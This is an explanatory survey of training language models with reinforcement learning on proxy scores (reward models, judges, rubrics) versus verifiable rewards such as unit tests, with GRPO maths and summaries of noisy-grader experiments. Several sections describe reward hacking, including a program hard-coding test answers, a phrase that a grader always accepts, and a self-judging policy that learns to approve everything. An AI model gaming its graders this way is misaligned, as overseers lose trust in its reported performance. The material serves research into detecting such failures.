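# Evaluation scores as rewards for training language models, compared with verifiable rewards

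## Verifiable rewards and the scores that replace them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on grades for its own outputs. The model writes one or more outputs in response to a prompt, and a grader assigns each output a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers usually do this late in training, once the model can already follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy".

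For some tasks, a short program can grade a model's output, and the reward it computes is called a verifiable reward. The program may compare the final answer to a maths problem with a known answer, or run generated code against unit tests, which check that the code returns the expected result for a given input. No such program exists for essays or medical advice, and even for code somebody has to write the tests. When a check is missing or inconvenient, developers train on a score instead, which may be a grade from another model, a tally of the written criteria the output meets, or an easily computed measurement of the text. Whether the resulting policy is as good as one trained on a verifiable reward depends partly on the score and partly on how the training algorithm uses it.

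### From reward to update

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, reduces the update to the product of a direction and a number. The direction is the change in the model's parameters that would make the sampled output more likely, and the number measures how good the output was. The number's sign determines whether the parameters move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far they move. The grader gives the policy only this number, without showing what a better output would have looked like.

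A raw reward makes a poor choice for that number, because 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and mediocre on an easy one. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second large model to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the expectation from other outputs to the same prompt. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

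$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In each round, the policy samples a group of outputs for every prompt (64 in DeepSeek's case), the grader scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. When there is one reward per output, every token (word or word piece) in the output gets the same advantage, so training discourages the correct lines in a failing program as much as the line with the bug. To limit the size of each update, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of what it was at sampling time, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a frozen reference copy.

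Suppose the policy writes four programs for one prompt, and only program A is correct. The table compares their advantages under unit tests and under a plausible quality score.

| Program | Correct? | Test reward | Advantage from tests | Score | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1.73 | 0.9 | 1.30 |
| B | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| C | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.97 |
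| D | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.97 |

The score ranks the correct program first, so anyone using it to pick the best of the four would choose correctly. When the score is used as a reward, however, program B gets a positive advantage even though it is wrong, so the update makes programs like B more likely. B's score matters only relative to the group's mean of 0.5. Halving all four scores, or subtracting 0.2 from each, would not change the advantages.

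Better calibration would not solve the problem with B either. A score is calibrated when it matches the frequency of success, so 30% of the programs that a perfectly calibrated grader scores at 0.7 are wrong. GRPO reinforces these wrong programs when the rest of their group scores lower. It also reinforces the correct programs with the same score, which is why a fallible score can still train a good policy.

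If all four programs fail, the tests give four zeros, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These scores provide a useful signal that the tests could not if the top-scored failure is nearly right, but if it only looks right, they train the policy to write programs that look right. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that small score differences can produce large advantages. Scores of 0.41, 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 produce the same four advantages, though gaps of a hundredth may be only grader noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely differ.

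### Where the name comes from

The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward minus a KL penalty, but replaces the learned reward with a function that gives a fixed amount (10 in its runs) for a correct output and zero otherwise. It used roughly 30,000 training prompts, half of them maths problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. The paper presents the method as a simplification of earlier work that had already trained models on matched answers or on the results of running code.

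Lambert, who worked on the recipe, recalls that the first choice of name was "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fits a maths problem with one right answer but fits code poorly, because many different programs can pass the same tests. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, then made the approach popular. Its developers chose rule-based checks over neural reward models because they thought the checks were harder to game.

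*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used rewards from a trained model instead of verifiable rewards, though that model's training labels came from checking answers by rule. *Tulu 3* includes an early trial of mixing the two kinds of reward. On grade-school maths problems, the verifiable reward alone gave better results than the verifiable reward plus a reward model's score, and the mixture made average performance across other tasks noisier. This is weak evidence about scores in general, because that reward model had learned general preferences between answers, not mathematical correctness.

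### The kinds of substitute

The most established substitute is the reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of outputs in which a person preferred one to the other. The standard formula sets the probability that output i beats output j to σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the outputs' scores and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so training does not tie a score of, say, 2.0 to any particular level of quality. Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a model's opinion. For maths and code, developers can instead train the reward model on outputs labelled correct or incorrect. They need a checker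 or an answer key to produce those labels, but not while the policy trains.

A judge is a language model that a developer prompts, or trains further, to grade outputs. A prompted judge needs no labelled data, but it must be able to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones on the task. This often requires a stronger model than the policy, or a reference answer to compare against.

A rubric breaks the judge's task into a list of written criteria, often weighted, each of which the judge marks as met or unmet. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, gives the example of a prompt that requires three bullet points, a mention of Paris, and no use of the word "travel". An output that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3, whereas a pass/fail reward would give it zero. A capable model now generally writes the criteria. In one prompt that Lambert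 reproduces, the model receives a science question with its reference answer and must write 7 to 20 criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes. A rubric can therefore depend on a reference answer even though the judge never sees one.

Some ways of scoring code take fewer resources. A static check analyses a program without running it to find faults such as undefined names, and needs neither a reference answer nor a second model. An overlap score measures how closely the output resembles a reference solution, so it needs a reference for every prompt, and correct programs score lower when they solve the problem differently from the reference.

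Finally, a model trained on records of past program runs can predict test results from the code alone. *RM -RF* (2026) applies a similar idea to unit tests, using a reward model to evaluate them without running them.

### Why developers want them

The usual reward for code is 1 if the program's output matches the expected output on every test and 0 otherwise. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that this reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy. Many programming problems have no such suite, and a faulty one misdirects training.

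Running tests also slows training, though how much depends on the model. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) timed training under several rewards in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. Two ordinary models, which write from left to right, took about twice as long to train with test execution as with the fastest checks (2.06 and 1.93 times). Test execution made almost no difference for two diffusion models, which refine a whole text in repeated passes, because generating their outputs was already so slow.

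Verifiable rewards can also be sparse, as with the four failing programs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, treats execution as the most faithful reward for turning a description into a program when tests exist, and names sparse feedback as its main difficulty. Developers can reduce this sparsity while still using verifiable rewards by making the reward proportional to the number of tests passed. However, partial credit also rewards incomplete outputs, as Dash and colleagues note about checklists.

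The last reason is that much valued work has no checker at all. When tests exist but are slow or sparse, researchers can train one policy on the tests and another on the score, then compare their performance. They can't do this without a checker, so direct comparisons come from maths, code and checkable instructions, where developers least need a substitute. Applying those results to essays or medical advice is extrapolation.

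### Unit tests are a proxy too

The true reward is the quality the designer wants, and a proxy reward is whatever stands in for it during training. Most of the proxies discussed here are learned or judged scores, but a unit test is also a proxy. Lambert illustrates verification with a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number and three tests, which check that inputs of 0, 1 and 10 return 0, 1 and 55. A program that returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for every other input passes all three tests and earns full reward, even though it does not compute Fibonacci numbers. More tests would catch this program, and weak test suites are common enough to matter, but no finite list of examples proves that a program is correct.

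The wrong program that passes is a false positive, a wrong output that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, give the example of a checker that compares strings and so marks "0.5" wrong when the answer key reads "1/2". They define the false-positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the grader's errors withhold rewards for correct outputs or give the policy rewards for wrong ones.

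Exploitation, also called reward hacking, begins when the policy learns to produce outputs that raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward. The policy can learn to exploit a grader's systematic errors, such as scoring an output too highly whenever it opens with a certain phrase, but it has nothing to learn from random errors. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

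There is some disagreement about how exposed verifiable rewards are to over-optimisation. Lambert writes that most maths and code set-ups don't use a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation in those domains. Gupta and Joshi object to treating any verifier as an oracle, since it is a program, and sometimes another model, with its own faults. The early evidence does not show that verifiable rewards are completely safe. *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation when its developers loosened the KL penalty. As the policy moved further from its starting point, average performance across all evaluations usually dropped. Still, a decent test suite is much closer to the true reward than an opinion about how the code reads, so it is reasonable to use verifiable rewards as the standard for comparison, provided they are not treated as the true reward itself.

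### Equal quality and survival under optimisation

Whether a score can replace a verifiable reward involves two questions that need different experiments. The first is whether training on the score produces an equally good policy. To answer it, a researcher trains two copies of a model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, one with the verifiable reward and one with the score, and compares them on tests that neither copy trained on. The second is whether a high score still indicates a good output after the policy is trained for thousands of updates to raise that score. Measuring the grader's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs before training cannot answer this, because the policy soon produces outputs unlike those in the set.

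Whether a score trains as good a policy as the tests and whether it keeps working under continued optimization are separate questions. A score with large random errors may train a worse policy simply because it slows learning, even if it has no flaw the policy can exploit. A score may also match the tests for a few hundred steps and fail later, so a short run can make it look as good as the tests without showing whether it will hold up in longer training.

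Dash and colleagues had a policy act as its own judge, marking its outputs against checklists, and kept a rule-based check of instruction-following aside for evaluation. By step 400, accuracy on that check had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward the policy gave itself had risen, so the reward curve alone would have made the run look successful. The policy had learned to answer yes to nearly everything when judging. This setup is extreme because the same parameters write and grade, and a separate, fixed judge would prevent this particular failure.

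Detecting such a failure requires a measurement that is not used in training. For code, this can be a second, hidden set of tests. Where no checker exists, researchers use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or a panel of judges that evaluates the policy but is never used to train it. This is a weaker safeguard than hidden tests because the reference judge may share the training judge's blind spots, in which case both judges' scores rise together.

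## What theory says a substitute reward must get right

The simplest theory of grading errors treats them as random. A grader either accepts an output, giving it a reward of 1, or rejects it, giving it 0. It accepts correct outputs at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong outputs at the false-positive rate (FPR), and nothing else about an output affects its chance of acceptance. Real graders rarely behave like this, but the random case shows how inaccurate a grader can be before training stops working.

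### The signal left after random errors

Let c be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The output's expected reward is

$$E[r \mid c] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,c$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean. If a share c̄ of the group is correct, the mean is FPR + (TPR − FPR)c̄ in expectation, which leaves

$$(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})(c - \bar{c}) = J\,(c - \bar{c})$$

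The lone FPR term cancels because every output receives it. The remainder is the signal a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by J = TPR − FPR. J is called Youden's index, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

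A grader with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 has a J of 0.7. If the policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time, 50 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and the grader accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 190 of the 950 wrong ones, so about 81% of the accepted outputs are wrong. The expected update still favors correct outputs. The average reward is 0.235, and correct outputs score 0.665 above it on average, while wrong ones score 0.035 below it. The 190 accepted wrong outputs gain probability, but the 760 rejected ones lose more in total.

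Individual groups are much less reliable than this average. With eight outputs per group, about 55% of groups contain no correct output and at least one wrong output that the grader accepts. A perfect verifier would give no update from such a group, but this grader gives one that is pure noise. The noise averages out over many groups, but this requires extra training.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument to a whole training run. Their model treats each prompt as a choice among a few recurring kinds of solution and follows p, the total probability of the wrong ones. With one correct kind and one wrong kind, p changes at the rate

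$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. When J is above zero, p falls towards zero and the policy improves. When J is zero, training has no systematic effect. When J is below zero, p rises towards one, and further training makes the policy worse.

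When J is positive, the model predicts that errors slow learning but do not change the final policy. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. The prediction about the final policy assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. A developer with a fixed training budget still ends up with a weaker policy. With a KL penalty, the pull towards the reference model balances the reward signal while some wrong outputs remain, and a smaller J leaves more of them. No value of J helps on a prompt that the policy never solves, because there is no correct output to reinforce.

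### Flipping the verdicts of unit tests

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 problems and randomly flipped the tests' pass/fail results at chosen rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight outputs per prompt and no KL penalty. They repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

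| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The grader from the worked example, in the second row, delivered 5.8 of the 8.0 points that perfect verdicts gave. At a J of zero the model's performance barely changed, and at −0.1 it collapsed almost completely. Rad and colleagues suggest that the collapse was so steep for such a small negative value because the failing model may have written longer outputs that ran past the length limit. The training software gives those a reward of zero even when they are heading towards a correct answer, which would have lowered J further. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually matches clean training.

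The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and false positives did more damage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, σ, can explain this. Gupta and Joshi point out that multiplying by J describes the signal exactly only if the algorithm just subtracts the mean. With the division, the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong outputs is J/σ. When 12.8% of outputs are correct, a grader that makes only false negatives accepts about 4% of outputs, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. A grader that makes only false positives accepts about 74%, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. These figures assume large groups. With groups of eight, the difference is smaller but has the same direction.

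By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once the policy solves more than half of its problems. Rad and colleagues instead connect their result to how fast the error rate shrinks late in training, but that part of their theory favours the grader without false negatives, so it cannot explain the result. At equal J, then, false positives do more harm only on problems that the policy usually fails.

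### AUC and calibration error

Many substitutes return a score instead of a verdict. A developer can turn the score into a verdict by accepting everything above a cutoff, and each cutoff has its own TPR and FPR. As *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) sets out, plotting TPR against FPR at every cutoff gives the ROC curve, and J at each cutoff is the curve's height above the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

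The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarises a grader's performance across all cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct outputs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the correct output scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, so the grader in the worked example has an AUC of 0.85. AUC and J usually agree for graders that give scores as well. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing judges, reports a correlation of 0.88 between them on its data.

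Both are safer guides than accuracy. When 5% of outputs are correct, a grader that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The grader with a J of 0.7 is right only 80.5% of the time.

Expected calibration error measures how far a grader's scores are from being calibrated. Outputs are grouped into bins by score, and the error is the average difference between each bin's average score and its share of correct outputs, weighted by bin size. If ten outputs score 0.9 and seven are correct, while another ten score 0.3 and two are correct, the differences are 0.2 and 0.1, and the expected calibration error is 0.15.

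A grader can have a low calibration error and a respectable AUC and still be unusable as a reward. Suppose three of four outputs are correct on an easy prompt, and one of four is correct on a hard prompt. A grader that gives 0.75 to every output on the easy prompt and 0.25 to every output on the hard one has a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.75 over all eight outputs. But outputs to the same prompt all get the same score, so every advantage in GRPO is zero. A grader that gives 0.02 to correct outputs and 0.01 to wrong ones is badly calibrated, yet it produces the same advantages as a perfect verifier. Developers training with GRPO should therefore measure AUC within each prompt, on outputs from the policy itself.

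### Why perfect ranking can teach slowly

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. The same is true of accuracy, the share of output pairs that the model ranks correctly, which most reward-model benchmarks report. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the distance between scores can matter more than accuracy.

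The central quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores across outputs the current policy would write for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such outputs. If the likely outputs all score about the same, the variance is low and the scores give training little basis for favoring any of them. The theorem sets a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times longer. The
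 limit applies to raising the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that low variance flattens the objective around the starting policy. The gradient is small there, and the higher derivatives are too small for it to grow quickly.

Even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly but scores the likely outputs so similarly that improvement takes arbitrarily long. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves the policy quickly, because it scores a single good output far above the rest. Another theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, because a model that separates the outputs of one policy may score all the likely outputs of another alike. The constructions and this theorem assume a simplified policy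 with a separate adjustable parameter for each output, and all of the theory assumes exact gradients.

To test the idea on real language models, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on several rewards put on a common scale. A strong reward model stood in for the true reward. Five learned reward models ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's outputs correctly, and their rewards had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth reward kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together, which reduced the variance to 0.11. The policy trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. In longer runs this advantage disappeared, because the true reward levelled off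 sooner under the learned model and sometimes fell.

After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.28, but the negative sign is partly due to the experiment's design, which compared only a handful of rewards and included one designed to be accurate and slow. High variance alone was not enough. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

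Unit tests can also give rewards with low variance. When a share c of outputs is correct, a pass/fail reward has a variance of c(1 − c), which is 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time. On very hard problems, the policy could therefore learn faster from a less accurate score with higher variance than from flawless tests.

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, which compares each output with the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. That division would undo a uniform squeezing of the scores, though it would also magnify grader noise. Some version of the effect does carry over to GRPO, since the best reward model varied with the policy there too.

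### Errors that harm, and errors that help

Another weakness of accuracy is that it counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. In the basic version of their model, an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage (its score minus the policy's average score). The harm from a wrong score therefore depends on how often the policy produces the output and on how the score compares with that average.

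| Error in the proxy reward | Condition | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score below the policy's average | The output is not the best one available | Harmless |
| Wrong score for a very unlikely output | Training is short enough for it to stay unlikely | Harmless |
| Low score for a mediocre output | The policy writes it more often than the best output | Helpful, because it prevents a stall |
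| Middling score for a bad output | The score is above average, and the policy writes the output more often than the best one | Harmful, because learning can stall |
| Very high score for a bad output | The output scores above the best one | Harmful, because it can lead to exploitation |

Surprisingly, some errors in a substitute reward can speed up training. Shang and colleagues simulate a policy whose best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8, and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best output and 20% for the mediocre one. The average reward is then −0.62, and the advantages are 1.62 and 1.42. The gradient multiplies each advantage by the output's probability, so the mediocre output's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best output's. Once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre output, the gradient nearly vanishes,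 which slows progress toward the best output. If the reward wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. The theorem shows that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best output is rare enough at the start.

A bad output with a middling score can cause the same problem. Program B in the earlier table was wrong but scored above its group's mean, so it is an example if the policy writes such programs more often than correct ones.

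Partial credit can work the same way. Shang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two checkable constraints. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In other cases of unequal difficulty, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting difficulty alone does not determine which reward is better.

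The proofs behind this classification cover only a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple linear policy. The stalling theorem also assumes that raising one output's probability does not directly help similar outputs, so learning the mediocre output need not block progress if it resembles the best one. The protection for unlikely outputs weakens with longer training, because how rare an output must be at the start grows exponentially with training time.

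The theory improved the evaluation of reward models only modestly. Shang and colleagues modified ranking accuracy so that a wrong ranking does not count when all the worse outputs score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The modified measure usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with those gains were all below 0.4, and some were negative.

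### Which measurements predicted the trained policy

An earlier experiment found much stronger predictors under different conditions. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and compared it with the results of actual training. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days. The best copy scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

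Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores. Among the measures based on checkable answers, AUC and pairwise accuracy did best, and mathematics was the most informative subject. Frick and colleagues rescaled the scores for each prompt before computing AUC, which removes much of the difference between easy and hard prompts. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots by overall quality had almost no predictive value. Its performance on its weakest categories was more informative than its average performance, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues focused on those categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

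The training method helps explain why accuracy predicted results so well here and so poorly for Razin and colleagues. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Each reward model scored 16 outputs per prompt. The top-scoring output became the preferred one, and an output at a random rank became the rejected one. Training used only the order of the scores, so their spread could not matter. The reward model also never graded new outputs from the policy during training, so the policy had little room to exploit it. The study, which covered nine reward models and one base model, is useful evidence about DPO, but it does not show that ranking accuracy will predict the result of reinforcement learning.

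### Errors that depend on what the policy writes

The J analysis assumes that all wrong outputs are equally likely to be accepted. A small change to the worked example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose 1% of the wrong outputs contain a phrase that the grader always accepts, and the grader accepts the other wrong outputs 19.2% of the time. The overall FPR is still 0.2 and J is still 0.7. But an output with the phrase now receives a reward of 1.0, while a correct output receives 0.9 on average, so the policy that maximises the reward writes the phrase every time without having to solve the problem. As the phrase spreads, the FPR approaches 1 and J falls to −0.1, the value at which Rad and colleagues' model collapsed.

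Rad and colleagues' equations allow the error rates to change over time but do not predict how the policy will change those rates, and the experiments held them fixed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately added errors tied to a recognisable feature and found that they can cause anything from a delay to a collapse, depending partly on how reliably the feature earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

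Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a matching theory for exploitable errors under group-relative training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) begins to address this gap with a small model of eight prompts, in which correct outputs and exploits earn the same reward. It tracks the ratio of exploits to correct outputs as training raises the acceptance rate. The model uses exact gradients of that rate, without GRPO's comparison within sampled groups, so it does not yet supply the missing counterpart to J.

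## Experiments that add known errors to a correct reward

The cleanest way to measure the effect of grading errors is to introduce them deliberately. A researcher starts with a trusted reward, such as unit tests or an answer key, corrupts it by a known rule and trains a policy on the result. The researcher then uses the original reward to compare this policy with one trained without the corruption. Rad and colleagues did this with randomly flipped test results. Other researchers have varied both the number and the pattern of the errors, and the pattern matters a great deal.

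### Flipped test results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, so the results for one problem form a grid of 16 rows and three columns. Plesner and colleagues flipped passes to failures and failures to passes with probability p, in four different units. The table gives the best scores of Qwen3 8B and a second open model, GLM4 9B, on 90 validation problems, marked by the real tests, when p was 10%.

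| What each flip changes | Qwen3 8B (runs) | GLM4 9B (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real test results) | 0.900 (4) | 0.905 (3) |
| One test result of one program | 0.854 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| All the results of one program | 0.864 (2) | 0.866 (1) |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 (2) | 0.891 (1) |
| The whole grid | 0.891 (6) | 0.900 (3) |

Errors that affected all 16 programs together reduced performance by about one point (0.01) or less, while errors that affected programs separately reduced it by 3 to 5 points. The size of that difference is uncertain because most rows are based on only one or two runs.

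Plesner and colleagues then varied p for flips of the whole grid, using three to six runs at each rate. Before training, the model scored 0.487. Each score below is the average of two fixed evaluations near the end of training, to avoid picking evaluations where a run scored high by chance.

| Flip rate | Runs | Late score | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – |
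| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The estimated loss stays below one point up to a flip rate of 20%, but the intervals include losses of 3 or 4 points, so these runs don't show that 20% is safe. The intervals also reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, and new problems would add uncertainty. The loss is clear at 40%. The 50% runs differed so much that their interval extends past the possible range of scores.

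### Why flipping a whole group leaves a signal

A flip of the whole grid turns every reward r into 1 − r. The group's mean m becomes 1 − m and the standard deviation stays the same, so each advantage keeps its size and changes sign. In a group of four with one correct program, advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 become −1.73 and 0.58, and the update points in exactly the wrong direction. But this happens only with probability p. The average advantage is

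$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At a flip rate of 20%, the average update points in the same direction as the clean one and is 60% as large. At 50%, the average update is zero. Plesner and colleagues caution that the formula describes a single update without clipping. They add that the optimiser rescales each update using earlier ones, which makes the formula an even less accurate guide to a real training run.

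All four kinds of flip have the same J, 1 − 2p, so J cannot explain why separate flips did more harm. The difference probably arises when all 16 programs are correct, which becomes common as the policy improves. Flipping the whole grid then gives 16 equal rewards, and the policy learns nothing from them. Flipping only one program's results gives that correct program an advantage of −3.87, because it looks like the only failure.

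The experiment's tolerance for errors carries over only partly to real graders, because Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. Each problem came up more than 30 times, and a wrong verdict on one pass was usually followed by a right one on the next. A real grader with a systematic flaw would make the same mistake on every pass.

The other is a penalty of −0.25 for outputs without a properly marked code block, which the flips never changed. Even at a flip rate of 50%, the policy could still learn to finish its answer and format it. Those runs peaked at 0.599 on average, about 11 points above the untrained model, while training with real tests gained 41 points. Some of the improvement in every run therefore comes from formatting, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain from real tests does not.

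Plesner and colleagues also tried separate rates for false positives and false negatives, but their design could not compare the effects of the two. Turning every pass in a group into a failure, or every failure into a pass, makes all the group's rewards equal. The advantages are then zero, so swapping the two rates leaves the training signal unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper for the advice to prioritise precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct), but the paper's latest version does not support that advice.

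A small experiment outside programming used multiple-choice science questions to train Qwen3 8B, with a slightly different algorithm. The score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with correct rewards, to 0.604 with 5% of the rewards flipped, and to 0.603 with 30% flipped. Each figure is the best score from a single run.

### A judge that predicts test results

Random flips only roughly imitate a judge's errors, so Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with real judges. The judge read a program and one of its tests and predicted whether the program would pass. This replaced running the tests, but the tests still had to be written. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652. The policies trained on real tests peaked at 0.900 and ended at 0.884.

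In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the score on real tests fell. This looks like over-optimisation, though the two curves are not strictly comparable because the reward was measured on training problems and the test score on validation problems. Plesner and colleagues did not identify an exploit.

These data are not enough to conclude that a judge needs an accuracy somewhere between those of the small and large judges. Each judge had only one training run, and peak scores vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.010 with real tests and 0.022 with 5% flips. Chance could therefore explain some of the 0.029 gap between the larger judge and the real tests. The smaller judge's gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance, but the two judges may differ in the kinds of mistakes they make as well as in the number.

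The accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it had trained. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, and the smaller one had lower precision. But precision depends on how often the policy is right. A judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones has a precision of 93% on a policy that is right 80% of the time, and 68% on a policy that is right 40% of the time. The smaller judge's lower precision could therefore have resulted from a worse policy as well as caused it. A fair comparison would have both judges grade the same outputs and would repeat each training run several times.

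### Flipped rewards for whole questions

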